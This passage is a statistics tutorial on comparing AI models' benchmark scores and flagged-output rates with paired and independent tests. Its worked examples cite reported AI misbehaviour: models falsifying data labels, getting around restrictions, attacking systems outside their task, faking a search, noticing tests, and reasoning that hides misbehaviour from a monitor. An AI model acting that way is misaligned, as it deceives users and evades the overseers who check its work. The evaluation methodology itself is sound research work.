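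Some benchmarks produce independent samples by default because a program generates new items for every run. The evaluator can usually give both models the same items by fixing the program's random seed. This is harder when the experiment involves people. In a study of how well people work with an AI assistant, a participant who has solved a problem with model A will remember it when using model B, so each participant may have to use only one model. In live traffic, too, each request normally goes to only one model.

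Miller points out that an analyst can compare two separately published scores even if the developers used different random subsets of a benchmark. The subsets will overlap a little by chance. If each developer draws 1,000 of 10,000 items, the subsets will share about 100, and if the two models' results on those items have a correlation of 0.5, the z-test overstates the variance of the difference by only about 5%.

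But the subsets must be random. If one developer removes ambiguous questions and the other doesn't, part of the gap in scores comes from the items, and no standard error corrects for that. Randomly matching A's items with B's doesn't help. The items in each pair are unrelated, so the correlation between their scores averages zero, and the p-value depends on an arbitrary matching.

### Why share the items anyway?

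An evaluator who can choose should usually give both models the same items, which removes about half the variance in the running example. Separate items are better for estimating the average of the two pass rates, since they cover more of the item population, but evaluators rarely want that average.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) finds a smaller gain from sharing items in prediction-powered evaluation, which combines a few human ratings with many automatic scores. An automatic score usually tracks the human rating of one system's output better than it tracks the difference between two systems' ratings, so it removes less noise from a paired comparison. Sharing items still gave the lower estimated variance in the experiments.

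### Partly shared items

Sometimes the models share some items but not others. The evaluator could discard the unshared items and use McNemar's test, or ignore the overlap and use the z-test. In 2015, Derrick, Dobson-McKittrick and colleagues, in *Test Statistics for Comparing Two Proportions with Partially Overlapping Samples*, proposed a test that uses all the results. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of items each model answered, s the number they share, and ρ the correlation on the shared items:

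Standard error = √[p̄(1 − p̄) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ − 2ρs/(n₁n₂))]

Dividing the difference in pass rates by this standard error gives z. With no shared items, this is the two-proportion z-test. With all items shared, it is nearly the same as McNemar's test on a large benchmark. If A and B each answered 1,000 items, with pass rates of 72% and 69% and a correlation of 0.5, the results are:

| Items in common | Standard error | z | p-value |
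|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.04 points | 1.47 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 1.77 points | 1.70 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 points | 2.08 | 0.04 |

Discarding the unshared items in the middle row would raise the standard error to 2.04 points, the same value as ignoring the overlap gives, because the smaller sample would cancel the whole gain from pairing.

Derrick and colleagues simulated 3,500 settings with no true difference, with between 10 and 500 observations in each group. The test's false-positive rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.5% in all of them. They also measured power, averaged over the sample sizes. For true rates of 50% and 30% and a positive correlation, it was:

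| Method | Power |
|---|---|
| z-test on the unshared observations only | 51% |
| McNemar's test on the shared observations only | 65% |
| Weighted combination of those two z values | 81% |
| Test using the formula above | 86% |

An R package, CRAN's *Partiallyoverlapping* (2018), runs the test.

### When runs fail

In model evaluations, the sets of items that two models complete often overlap only partly because some runs crash. If few results are missing, dropping the affected items does little harm. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares each pair of models on the 156 to 160 tasks that both completed. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) is stricter and keeps only the 116 programming tasks on which all six of its set-ups gave a valid result. Every comparison then uses the same tasks, but one unreliable set-up can remove a task from every comparison.

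Neither approach is safe if failures are related to difficulty. For instance, the code-review study excludes timeouts, and hard tasks probably time out more often. Dropping timeouts raises the score of the set-up that timed out, although a user would probably count a timeout as a failure. It makes more sense to drop a run when the testing software caused the failure.

A simple check is to count the missing runs as failures and see whether the conclusion changes. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a coding model before and after further training. On Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks, the original passed 1 of 74 tasks. The trained version passed 8 of 66, and the testing software failed on the other eight. Counting those eight as failures gives 8 passes against 1 on the same 74 tasks. If the trained version also passed the task that the original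 passed, the discordant tasks split 7 to 0 and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.016. If it didn't, they split 8 to 1 and the p-value is 0.039. The improvement is significant either way.

### What can two total scores show?

The same reasoning works for larger totals, though it leaves a wider range. Suppose the better model gets a items right and the other gets b right, out of the same n. The lead, a − b, is known, and the paired z is the lead divided by the square root of the number of discordant items. The totals limit that number:

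Fewest discordant items = a − b

Most discordant items = a + b or 2n − a − b, whichever is smaller

The number of discordant items, which only one model passes, is lowest when the better model passes everything the other does, and highest when the models share as few passes as possible. If the models get 720 and 690 out of 1,000 items right, between 30 and 590 items can be discordant, so the paired z lies between 1.24 and 5.48. The correlations at these two limits are −0.42 and 0.93, using a formula Kotawala gives for the possible correlations between two right-or-wrong scores.

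If the correlation between the models' results is zero or positive, at most about 416 items can be discordant, and the paired z is at least 1.47, the value from the independent-samples test. The independent-samples test is then a safe fallback when its result is significant, because the paired result would be significant too. A value of 1.47 is not significant, but the paired result still might be. This reasoning covers only correlation between the models, and related items can still make both tests understate the uncertainty.

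The limits can also settle a comparison without any assumption about the correlation. The paired z can't exceed the square root of the lead in items, so a lead of three items or fewer can't be significant at the 5% level, however large the benchmark is. A large enough lead is significant even if the number of discordant items is as high as possible.

The guarantee is less exact when there are few passes. On Terminal-Bench 4, the original coding model passed none of 66 tasks and the trained version passed five. These totals determine the joint table, which has five discordant tasks, all favoring the trained version. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer* reports a p-value of 0.029 from Boschloo's test, an exact test for independent samples that is less conservative than Fisher's. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives 0.031, but the exact version gives 0.06. For counts this small, an evaluator should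 work out the possible tables and test each one.

### The case of *Let Androids Dream*

Zhang and Niu (2025), in *Let Androids Dream*, use the z-test as a fallback and explain why. Their method, LAD, helps a model interpret visual metaphors, such as those in cartoons and posters, by having it describe the image, search for cultural background, and then reason about the meaning. They tested it on two full benchmarks, II-Bench in English and CII-Bench in Chinese, and on S100, a sample of 50 items from each.

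Zhang and Niu reconstructed the number of correct answers from the reported percentages and ran unpaired z-tests. They note that McNemar's test would need each system's result on each item. They also note that the z-test ignores the fact that the systems answered the same items, which makes it conservative if their results are positively correlated. They say such correlation is typical, but they could not verify it, and they therefore describe their p-values as approximate.

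The limits from the totals allow further analysis. The table covers all eight of their comparisons and uses the absolute value of z. LAD runs on GPT-4o-mini in every comparison.

| Benchmark | LAD compared with | Items right | Independent z | Possible paired z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II-Bench, 1,399 items | GPT-4o-mini alone | 1,136 and 888 | 10.48 | 8.9 to 15.7 |
| II-Bench | GPT-4o | 1,136 and 1,016 | 5.38 | 4.7 to 11.0 |
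| II-Bench | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1,136 and 1,133 | 0.14 | 0.13 to 1.73 |
| CII-Bench, 800 items | GPT-4o-mini alone | 430 and 285 | 7.29 | 5.4 to 12.0 |
| CII-Bench | GPT-4o | 430 and 433 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 1.73 |
| S100 English, 50 items | GPT-4o-mini alone | 37 and 22 | 3.05 | 2.3 to 3.9 |
| S100 English | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 37 and 38 | 0.23 | 0.20 to 1.00 |
| S100 Chinese, 50 items | GPT-4o-mini alone | 26 and 21 | 1.00 | 0.73 to 2.24 |

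The four significant differences would be significant at any possible correlation, even a negative one. Three others are leads of one or three items, which are too small to be significant in any paired test. Only the S100 Chinese comparison depends on the missing item-level results. Its paired z exceeds 1.96 only if LAD corrected exactly five of the original model's wrong answers and got none of its right answers wrong. Results on the full CII-Bench already show that LAD helps in Chinese.

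For a sample as small as S100, Bowyer and colleagues' "unpaired Bayes" method is a useful alternative. It estimates each pass rate separately and subtracts one from the other, so it needs only the totals. On the Chinese items, it gives a probability of about 84% that LAD is better. Bowyer and colleagues consider it reasonable even for shared items, and it is easier to program than their paired method.

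Reconstructing counts from percentages can introduce a small error. A percentage reported to one decimal place determines the exact count on benchmarks of up to about 1,000 items. On MMLU, which has 14,042 items, it only narrows the count to a range of about 14, which matters when two models are nearly tied.

### Assuming a correlation

When the limits are too wide to settle the question, an evaluator can assume a typical correlation. For models with similar pass rates:

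Estimated paired z = independent z/√(1 − ρ)

Assuming ρ = 0.5 raises the z value in the running example from 1.47 to 2.08, which gives a p-value of 0.04. If the true correlation were 0.3, the correct z would be 1.76 and the lead would not be significant.

The risk is that an assumption that is too high produces false positives. These are the false-positive rates of a test that assumes 0.5 and has a stated rate of 5%:

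| True correlation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% |

The danger in the second row is realistic, since 0.25 was the lowest correlation Kotawala measured among 40 pairs of open models. Small errors in the correlation also matter when a comparison is close. When Kotawala shifted each measured correlation by 0.1 in either direction, the answer to whether the benchmark had enough items changed for 3 of the 40 pairs and for 2 of the 9 neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro.

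Card and colleagues suggest predicting how often two models agree from their scores. Their formula, fitted to ten strong models on the GLUE language tests, is:

Share of items on which the models agree ≈ 0.41 + 0.58 × the lower pass rate − 0.47 × the gap

For pass rates of 72% and 69%, the formula predicts agreement on about 80% of the items, close to the 79% in the running example. It fit the GLUE data very well, but those data are from 2020 and most of the models in them had higher scores. An evaluator should check the formula on a few newer models before relying on it.

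A more transparent option is to report how high the correlation would need to be for the result to be significant:

Correlation needed = 1 − (independent z/1.96)²

For the running example this is 0.44. At least a quarter of Kotawala's 40 pairs had a lower correlation, so A's lead is uncertain.

### Shared items in recent papers

If even a slight correlation between the two models' results would make a difference significant, a non-significant result from the independent-samples test is very probably a missed difference. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer*, the original coding model solved 439 of 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and the trained version solved 474. The paper reports a p-value of 0.059, treating the two runs as independent and noting that this is conservative if their results are positively correlated. A correlation of just 0.07 would make the improvement significant. Wang's data on models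 from training runs give a correlation of about 0.6 on this benchmark, which would lower the p-value to about 0.003.

Other papers use unpaired tests on shared items without discussing the pairing. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) used two methods to train models to be warm towards users and tested which method left the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Both versions of each model received the same two sets of prompts, one of 300 and one of 265. Cheung and Yang compared the two versions' rates with two-proportion z-tests and lowered the significance cut-off to 0.0125 because they made four comparisons on each set.

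Eight of the paper's 16 results passed the stricter cut-off, which uses 2.50 instead of 1.96 in the formula for the needed correlation. The Mistral 7B comparison with a p-value of 0.014 would also pass if the two versions' results had a correlation of only about 0.03. If the correlation were 0.5 in every comparison, six more results would pass. Two versions of one model probably refuse many of the same prompts, so the paper may understate the evidence for its own method.

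*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares models on shared benchmarks with Welch's test, which also assumes independent samples but doesn't assume equal variances. It calculates each test from the two models' average scores and standard errors, then applies a Bonferroni correction. The correction makes an already conservative test stricter, so many pairs reported as not significantly different may differ significantly on a paired test.

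### What should evaluators publish?

The best solution is to publish every model's result on every item, with a stable identifier for each item. For right-or-wrong scores this takes one bit per result, so ten models' results on all of MMLU would fit in about 18 kilobytes. The file doesn't need to contain the questions or answers, so even the owner of a private benchmark can publish one. Another evaluator could then test a new model on the same items and compare it with the earlier models without rerunning them.

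Evaluators should also say which runs failed and how they scored them. Zhang and Niu, for example, report counting refusals as wrong answers and having 49 scored Chinese items instead of 50 for a few models because a request kept failing.

If item-level results can't be public, publishing the two discordant counts for each pair still lets readers run McNemar's test, and adding the number of items lets them calculate a confidence interval. *IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify people, places and other entities from indirect clues in personal recollections, publishes these counts. Adding worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its score from 35.06% to 41.11%, with 400 items gained and 120 lost. The paired z is 12.3, about twice the value from the independent-samples test.

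Published counts also let readers check the results. The difference in the number of items the two models got right, divided by the difference in their pass rates, should equal the number of items on the benchmark. For three of the four comparisons that *IRC-Bench* reports, this calculation gives about 4,630 items. For the fourth, which adds examples to a smaller model's prompt, it gives about 3,500. Either that comparison used fewer items or one of its figures is wrong, and readers could not have found this discrepancy from the pass rates alone.

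## How should flagged-output rates be compared?

The right test for comparing two flagged-output rates depends on how the evaluator collected the outputs. Outputs from the same prompts are paired data, while outputs from users split at random between two models are independent samples. When flags are rare, paired and independent-sample tests give nearly the same answer unless many of the same prompts produce flags for both models. A classifier that makes more mistakes on one model's outputs than on the other's is a bigger problem than the choice of test, because it biases the measured difference between the rates.

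### How evaluators collect the outputs

To get a flagged-output rate, an evaluator has a classifier (often another language model) or a human reviewer read a model's outputs and mark the unwanted ones. The outputs can come from several sources:

| Source of the outputs | What links the two models' results | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Both models answer a fixed set of prompts | Each prompt | Flags on each prompt |
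| Both models continue the same recorded conversations | Each conversation | Flags on each conversation |
| Live users, split at random between the models | Nothing, but one user's messages are related | Results for each user |
| New conversations for each model from shared starting instructions | Each instruction | Each model's average for each instruction |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a fixed set of prompts to test how models handle harmful requests. Without a system prompt, 5.33% of Fable 5.1's responses were harmful by the grader's standard, compared with 3.66% for Claude Opus 5. The card gives a margin of error for each model (0.73 points for Fable 5.1 and 0.16 for Opus 5) but none for the gap. If these are 95% margins and the samples are treated as independent, the gap is 1.67 ± 0.75 points, which is significant even without pairing.

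Recorded conversations are closer to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next response. If two models continue the same conversations, their flags are paired.

A rate measured in replay should be compared with another rate measured in replay, because replays differ from live use. In "calculator hacking", for example, a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system.

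### Live traffic

A company can also assign each user at random to model A or model B. The two groups of users are then independent samples, but messages within a group are not independent, because one person may send hundreds of similar requests.

Suppose models A and B each receive 200,000 messages from 10,000 users, and the classifier flags 60 of A's outputs and 100 of B's. A two-proportion z-test on messages gives z = 3.2, which greatly overstates the evidence against B if 45 of its flags came from one user who kept asking for the same forbidden thing. If 50 of A's users and 52 of B's had at least one flag, the same test on users gives z = 0.2.

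Counting users makes a model whose users send more messages look worse, because each message is another chance of a flag. An evaluator who wants the rate per message can still use it, but should calculate its standard error from the variation between users.

Without random assignment, a company can only compare traffic before and after it switches models, and the users or their requests may also have changed. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four deployments. For the typical kind, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A z-test on two periods ignores such variation, so with enough traffic it will show a significant difference even when the model is the same.

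Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models and found that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In the card, Anthropic gives no interval for this rate but describes it as "probably below" that of the earlier Mythos 5. It also notes that changes in its internal safeguards and instructions may explain an apparent rise in one related behaviour. This caution is appropriate because no significance test can separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

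### New conversations from shared instructions

In longer safety tests, a second model often plays the user. Each reply from the tested model affects what the simulated user writes next, so two tested models that start from the same instructions soon end up in different conversations.

Anthropic tests responses to covert influence campaigns with 16 scenarios and generates 10 conversations from each. Some scenarios are harder for both models, so their results are linked by scenario. An evaluator can calculate each model's flagged-output rate in each scenario and run a paired test on the 16 differences. Pairing individual conversations would be arbitrary, because model A's third conversation in a scenario has no particular connection to model B's third.

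Comparing responses scenario by scenario could matter when results are close. In Anthropic's child-safety conversations, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time, with a margin of 6 points, and Mythos 5 did so 89% of the time, with a margin of 5. If the two samples are treated as independent, the 5-point gap has a margin of about 7.8 points. A comparison by scenario might narrow that margin enough to show a real regression, but the published rates aren't enough to calculate the narrower margin.

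### When flags are rare, only overlap matters

Suppose two models answer the same 2,000 prompts, and the classifier flags 12 of A's outputs and 25 of B's. The two-proportion z-test gives z = 2.15. If no prompt produces a flag for both models, McNemar's test gives 13/√37 = 2.14, almost the same.

The reason is that unrelated rare events hardly ever coincide. If the two models' flags were unrelated, the expected number of prompts with flags for both would be 12 × 25/2,000, or 0.15. Zero overlap is therefore about what the independent-samples test assumes. Let x and y be the two models' numbers of flags, and let w be the number of prompts on which both get one. When flags are rare:

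Independent z ≈ (y − x)/√(x + y)

McNemar's z = (y − x)/√(x + y − 2w)

The tests differ only through w. These are the results for different amounts of overlap in the example:

| Prompts with flags for both | Only A flagged | Only B flagged | McNemar's z | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 25 | 2.14 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 8 | 21 | 2.41 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 4 | 17 | 2.84 | 0.007 |
| 12 | 0 | 13 | 3.61 | 0.0002 |

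Overlap also narrows the confidence interval. In *How to Compare Two Dependent Proportions*, Lewis and Sauro recommend adding about 0.5 to each of the four counts in the 2×2 table before calculating the interval as usual. For the gap of 0.65 points, this gives an interval of 0.05 to 1.25 points with no overlap and 0.19 to 1.11 points with an overlap of eight.

As with very high pass rates, the two models' results cannot be strongly negatively correlated when flagged outputs are rare. At these flag rates, the correlation is only −0.01 even if no item is flagged for both models, so ignoring the pairing will hardly ever produce a false positive.

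The two models' flagged outputs are likely to come from the same prompts when a few prompts are dangerous for any model, such as a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training) that works on both. This overlap is less likely when a flag depends mostly on chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a paired comparison. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra on 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol on 73 (0.135%). The card's text gives no interval for these rates and no count of tasks flagged for both models.

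The number of tasks that produced a flag for both models is missing, but the difference in flags is significant whatever that number is, provided that the tasks are unrelated. McNemar's z is 3.77 if no task produced a flag for both, and 6.24 if every task that produced a flag for Astra also produced one for Sol. The exact p-value is at most about 0.0002. Some tasks probably came from the same employee or project, which would weaken the evidence somewhat.

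Rare flags require a large sample. With no overlap, an evaluator would need about 30,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between these two rates. On 2,000 tasks, the expected numbers of flags are 1.3 and 2.7, too few to show a difference.

### Exact tests for a handful of flags

Suppose model A gets no flags on 2,000 prompts and model B gets five on the same prompts. The two-proportion z-test gives z = 2.24 and a p-value of 0.025. But the exact version of McNemar's test, which assumes each flag was equally likely to fall on either model, gives a p-value of 0.06, so the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level.

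The 2,000 prompts don't make the normal approximation safe, because its accuracy depends on the number of flags, and five is too few.

When flags are rare, Fisher's exact test on independent samples of equal size gives almost the same p-value as McNemar's exact test on shared prompts. With either test, if one model has no flags, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Less conservative options are the mid-p version of McNemar's test for shared prompts and Boschloo's test for independent samples.

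If the samples differ in size, a flagged output is more likely to come from the larger one even when the underlying rates are equal. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran Astra on a simulated research task where it could falsify data labels. According to OpenAI, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. If the explanation had no effect, each falsification would have a one-in-three chance of coming from the ordinary runs. The chance that all 17 would do so is (1/3)¹⁷, or less than one in 100 million. The explanation clearly changed Astra's behaviour on this task, but these runs can't show whether it would work on others.

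Most small counts are less decisive. Anthropic tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When the models were operating a computer, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic calls the difference indistinguishable from noise, which is consistent with the p-value of 0.45 from Fisher's test. But even Fisher's test assumes that the attacks are independent, and here the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, with all five successes against Opus 5 coming from one scenario.

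Intervals have the same problem with small counts. Anthropic reports a harmless rate of 99.90% for Fable 5.1 on child-safety prompts, with a margin of 0.15 points, so the interval extends past 100%. Even a corrected interval can conflict with the test result. In one of Lewis and Sauro's examples, 15 people tried two designs of a product. Six succeeded only with the first design and one only with the second. The adjusted 95% interval for the difference is 0.1 to 59.1 points, which excludes zero, but the p-value is above 0.05 (0.07 with the mid-p version of the test and 0.125 with the exact version). Lewis and Sauro call the result significant, using a 10% cut-off for the p-value. It is safer to conclude that seven disagreements are too few to show which design is better.

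### What do zero flags show?

If a model's true flagged-output rate is θ, the chance of no flags on n independent outputs is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when θ is about 3/n, so if no outputs are flagged, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for θ is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Outputs with no flags | Upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
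| 20,000 | 0.015% |

Apollo found no falsified labels in 20,000 runs, so the true rate on that task could still be as high as 0.015%. Reporting this limit is better than reporting 0% with no interval, which is what Anthropic does for Fable 5.1's refusals of harmless requests.

The upper confidence limit on the true rate depends on how many of the outputs are independent. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 environments with 10 attacks in each, and none of the 1,100 attacks succeeded with all safeguards switched on. If all the attacks are independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.27%. If attacks in the same environment nearly always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 110 independent results and the limit is 2.7%.

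Two models with no flagged outputs on a test may still have different rates in live traffic. Williams and colleagues compared replays with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. No model produced unsafe output on its extremism prompts, so the test could not predict any change between models. In live traffic, extremist outputs rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and rates changed by more than a factor of two in the next two releases as well.

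When one count is zero, Williams and colleagues add half a flag to each count and one to each sample size so that they can calculate a ratio between the rates without dividing by zero. Zero and five flags on 2,000 prompts then become 0.5 and 5.5, a ratio of 11. This ratio depends heavily on the added half flag, so evaluators shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

A rate of zero also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked a decoy system planted outside its assigned cybersecurity task, whereas Sol did in 55.4% of attempts. But when the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges with different opportunities to overstep, it took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Explicitly forbidding internet access reduced this to 2 of 500. OpenAI warns that a zero on its test doesn't show that Astra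 would respect every boundary in real use.

### When the classifier is wrong

All these calculations concern the rate of flags, which can differ from the rate of unwanted outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula that connects them. Let θ be the true rate of unwanted outputs. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of unwanted outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves alone:

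Flagged-output rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, subtracting one model's rate from the other's gives:

Gap in flags = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × gap in true rates

If the classifier has the same error rates on both models' outputs, its errors shrink the gap between the flagged-output rates but don't reverse it, as long as the classifier is better than chance. The errors make a real difference harder to detect without creating a false one.

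Classifier error rates that differ between models are a more serious problem. Suppose 1% of each model's outputs are truly unwanted and the classifier catches 90% of them. It wrongly flags 1% of A's acceptable outputs and 2% of B's, perhaps because B discusses dangerous subjects more openly. The expected flagged-output rates are 1.89% for A and 2.88% for B. The z statistic for independent samples is about 2.1 with 2,000 prompts and about 6.5 with 20,000, so more data makes the wrong conclusion, that B produces more unwanted outputs, look more certain. McNemar's test has the same problem.

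Anthropic's results on harmful requests show how response style can affect flag rates. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from prompts about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related harm-reduction details, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grader is deliberately strict and flagged many of these responses even when they discouraged drug use. Whether these flags are errors depends on what the evaluator wants to measure, but an extra flag doesn't necessarily mean the response helped someone do harm.

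In OpenAI's replay, the bias may favour Astra, the newer model. The monitor judged misbehaviour partly from each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' does. Assuming the monitor makes no false flags, both models would have misbehaved equally often if its sensitivity for Astra were 47% of its sensitivity for Sol (34/73). That would be a large drop, and OpenAI says many highly destructive acts can be recognised from the actions alone. But a smaller drop is plausible, so Astra's true improvement may be less than the 53% reduction in flags.

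On 9.6% of tasks, Astra also wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed signs of this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out test awareness that didn't appear in what a model wrote.

### Correcting the rates

An evaluator can estimate the classifier's errors by having people label some of the outputs, and then solve the formula for the true rate:

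Estimated true rate = (flagged-output rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for this estimate and a method for choosing which outputs to label. The estimate becomes unstable if the classifier is only slightly better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

To compare two models' flagged-output rates, people need to label outputs from both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of error estimates for several models assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on all of them. That assumption would hide the bias that makes a comparison misleading when the error rates differ.

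The correction works poorly for rare flags. If the flagged-output rate is 0.6% and specificity is 99.5%, most flags are false, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity estimate could roughly double the corrected rate or reduce it to zero. Measuring specificity that precisely would take human labels on about 19,000 acceptable outputs.

Flags are usually few enough for people to review them all without knowing which model produced each one. OpenAI's comparison, for example, had only 107 serious flags. This review removes most false flags from both counts, and the evaluator can then run the paired or independent test on the confirmed ones. Missed cases are harder to find because a random sample of unflagged outputs will contain very few. Lowering the classifier's threshold for both models and reviewing the additional flags would reveal some of them and show whether the classifier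 misses more from one model than from the other.

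## What if answers are sampled repeatedly or items are related?

Several answers to one item are not independent observations, and neither are several questions about one passage. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small and produces too many false differences, whereas ignoring pairing usually has the opposite effect. An evaluator can correct this by averaging the answers to each item, grouping related items, and basing the standard error on the differences between the models in each group. The right standard error also depends on whether the evaluator cares only about the benchmark's own items or about a population of items.

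### Two sources of chance

Wang distinguishes prediction noise, the randomness in a model's answers, from data noise, the randomness in the selection of items. Rerunning a benchmark reveals only prediction noise, because the items stay the same.

Data noise can exist without any prediction noise. In one of Wang's examples, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and each model repeats its own answers every time it is run. B is certainly better on these 100 questions, but A could easily score higher on 100 new ones, since the standard error of each pass rate is 5 points.

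Only prediction noise matters if you care about a specific set of items, such as the published questions of a driving test or a few important open problems in mathematics. Both kinds of noise matter if you want to generalise to an item population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the pass rate on the benchmark's own items "benchmark accuracy" and the pass rate over the item population "generalized accuracy".

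### Are two models' answers independent once the items are fixed?

Once the items are fixed, the two models' answers are independent, and Wang's calculations rely on this. The covariance between the models' chance errors is then zero, so a defender of the two-proportion z-test could argue that it is right for anyone who cares only about these items.

However, the z-test's variance is still wrong, because items differ in difficulty. Let u be a model's probability of passing a particular item. The variance of its score on that item is u(1 − u), and averaging over the items gives:

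Average of u(1 − u) = p(1 − p) − variance of u

The z-test uses p(1 − p), which includes the variance of u, and that variance reflects differences in difficulty between items. If the items are fixed, every run includes the same hard items, so these differences add nothing to the chance error.

Take again the example in which u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its variance is 1/12 and the average of u(1 − u) is 1/6. Suppose that this holds for both models and that the two models' values of u have a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 1/24. The variance of the difference on one item depends on the question:

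| What the evaluator wants to know | Variance of the difference | Standard error with 1,000 items | z-test's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better over the item population, when each answers its own random items | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 2.24 points | 5.0% |
| Which model is better over the item population, when both answer the same random items | 1/2 − 2/24 = 5/12 | 2.04 points | 3.2% |
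| Which model is better on these exact items | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 1.83 points | 1.6% |

The z-test is therefore conservative for shared items whichever question the evaluator asks. The effect is small here because the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong scores is only 1/6. Their underlying probabilities of answering correctly have a correlation of 0.5, but randomness in the individual answers makes the scores less correlated. On real benchmarks, the scores themselves typically have a correlation of about 0.5.

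McNemar's test and the paired z-test estimate the 5/12 in the second row. If the evaluator cares only about the exact items, these tests are also conservative, with a false-positive rate of 2.8% in this example. Correcting this requires at least two answers per item, to separate prediction noise from differences in difficulty. With only one answer, a pass could come from an item that the model always passes or from one that it passes half the time.

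### Several answers to each item

Suppose each model answers each of the 1,000 items 10 times. The benchmark still contains only 1,000 random draws from the item population, and an unusually hard item lowers all 10 of its scores together. If the evaluator wants to know about that population, running the z-test on all 10,000 answers per model would wrongly treat them as independent.

With K answers per item, pooling gives a variance of 1/(2K) for the difference on one item in the evenly spread example. The true variance is:

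1/12 + 1/(3K)

The first term is the data noise, which stays the same however many times the models answer each item. The second is the prediction noise, which shrinks as K grows.

| Answers per item | Pooled z-test's standard error | True standard error | False-positive rate of the pooled z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 points | 2.04 points | 3% |
| 2 | 1.58 points | 1.58 points | 5% |
| 4 | 1.12 points | 1.29 points | 9% |
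| 10 | 0.71 points | 1.08 points | 20% |
| 100 | 0.22 points | 0.93 points | 64% |

At two answers per item, the error from ignoring the pairing happens to cancel the error from pooling. Pooling more than two answers per item produces too many false positives, and the problem gets worse as the number of answers grows.

Matching the repeats doesn't solve this. An evaluator could pair A's first answer to each item with B's first, A's second with B's second, and so on, then run McNemar's test on all 10,000 pairs. In the example, the false-positive rate would be 24%, compared with 20% for the pooled z-test, whose standard error is larger because it ignores the pairing. NVIDIA's nel compare command matches repeats this way.

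The sound method is to average first:

1. Calculate the share of each model's answers to an item that are right, for example 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B.
2. Subtract one share from the other to get a single difference for the item, here 0.3.
3. Run a paired z-test or permutation test on the 1,000 differences.

The sample size is the number of items, not the number of answers. The spread of the differences includes both kinds of noise, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate them separately. The method also works if one model answered each item 10 times and the other three times.

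If the evaluator cares only about the exact items, pooling is less harmful. All 10,000 answers are then independent, and the pooled z-test is conservative, with a false-positive rate of 1.6% at any K. A better standard error uses only the variation among answers to the same item. Let s² be the variance of a model's K scores on an item, calculated with K − 1 in the denominator:

Standard error for fixed items = √[sum over the items of (s² for A + s² for B)/K]/n

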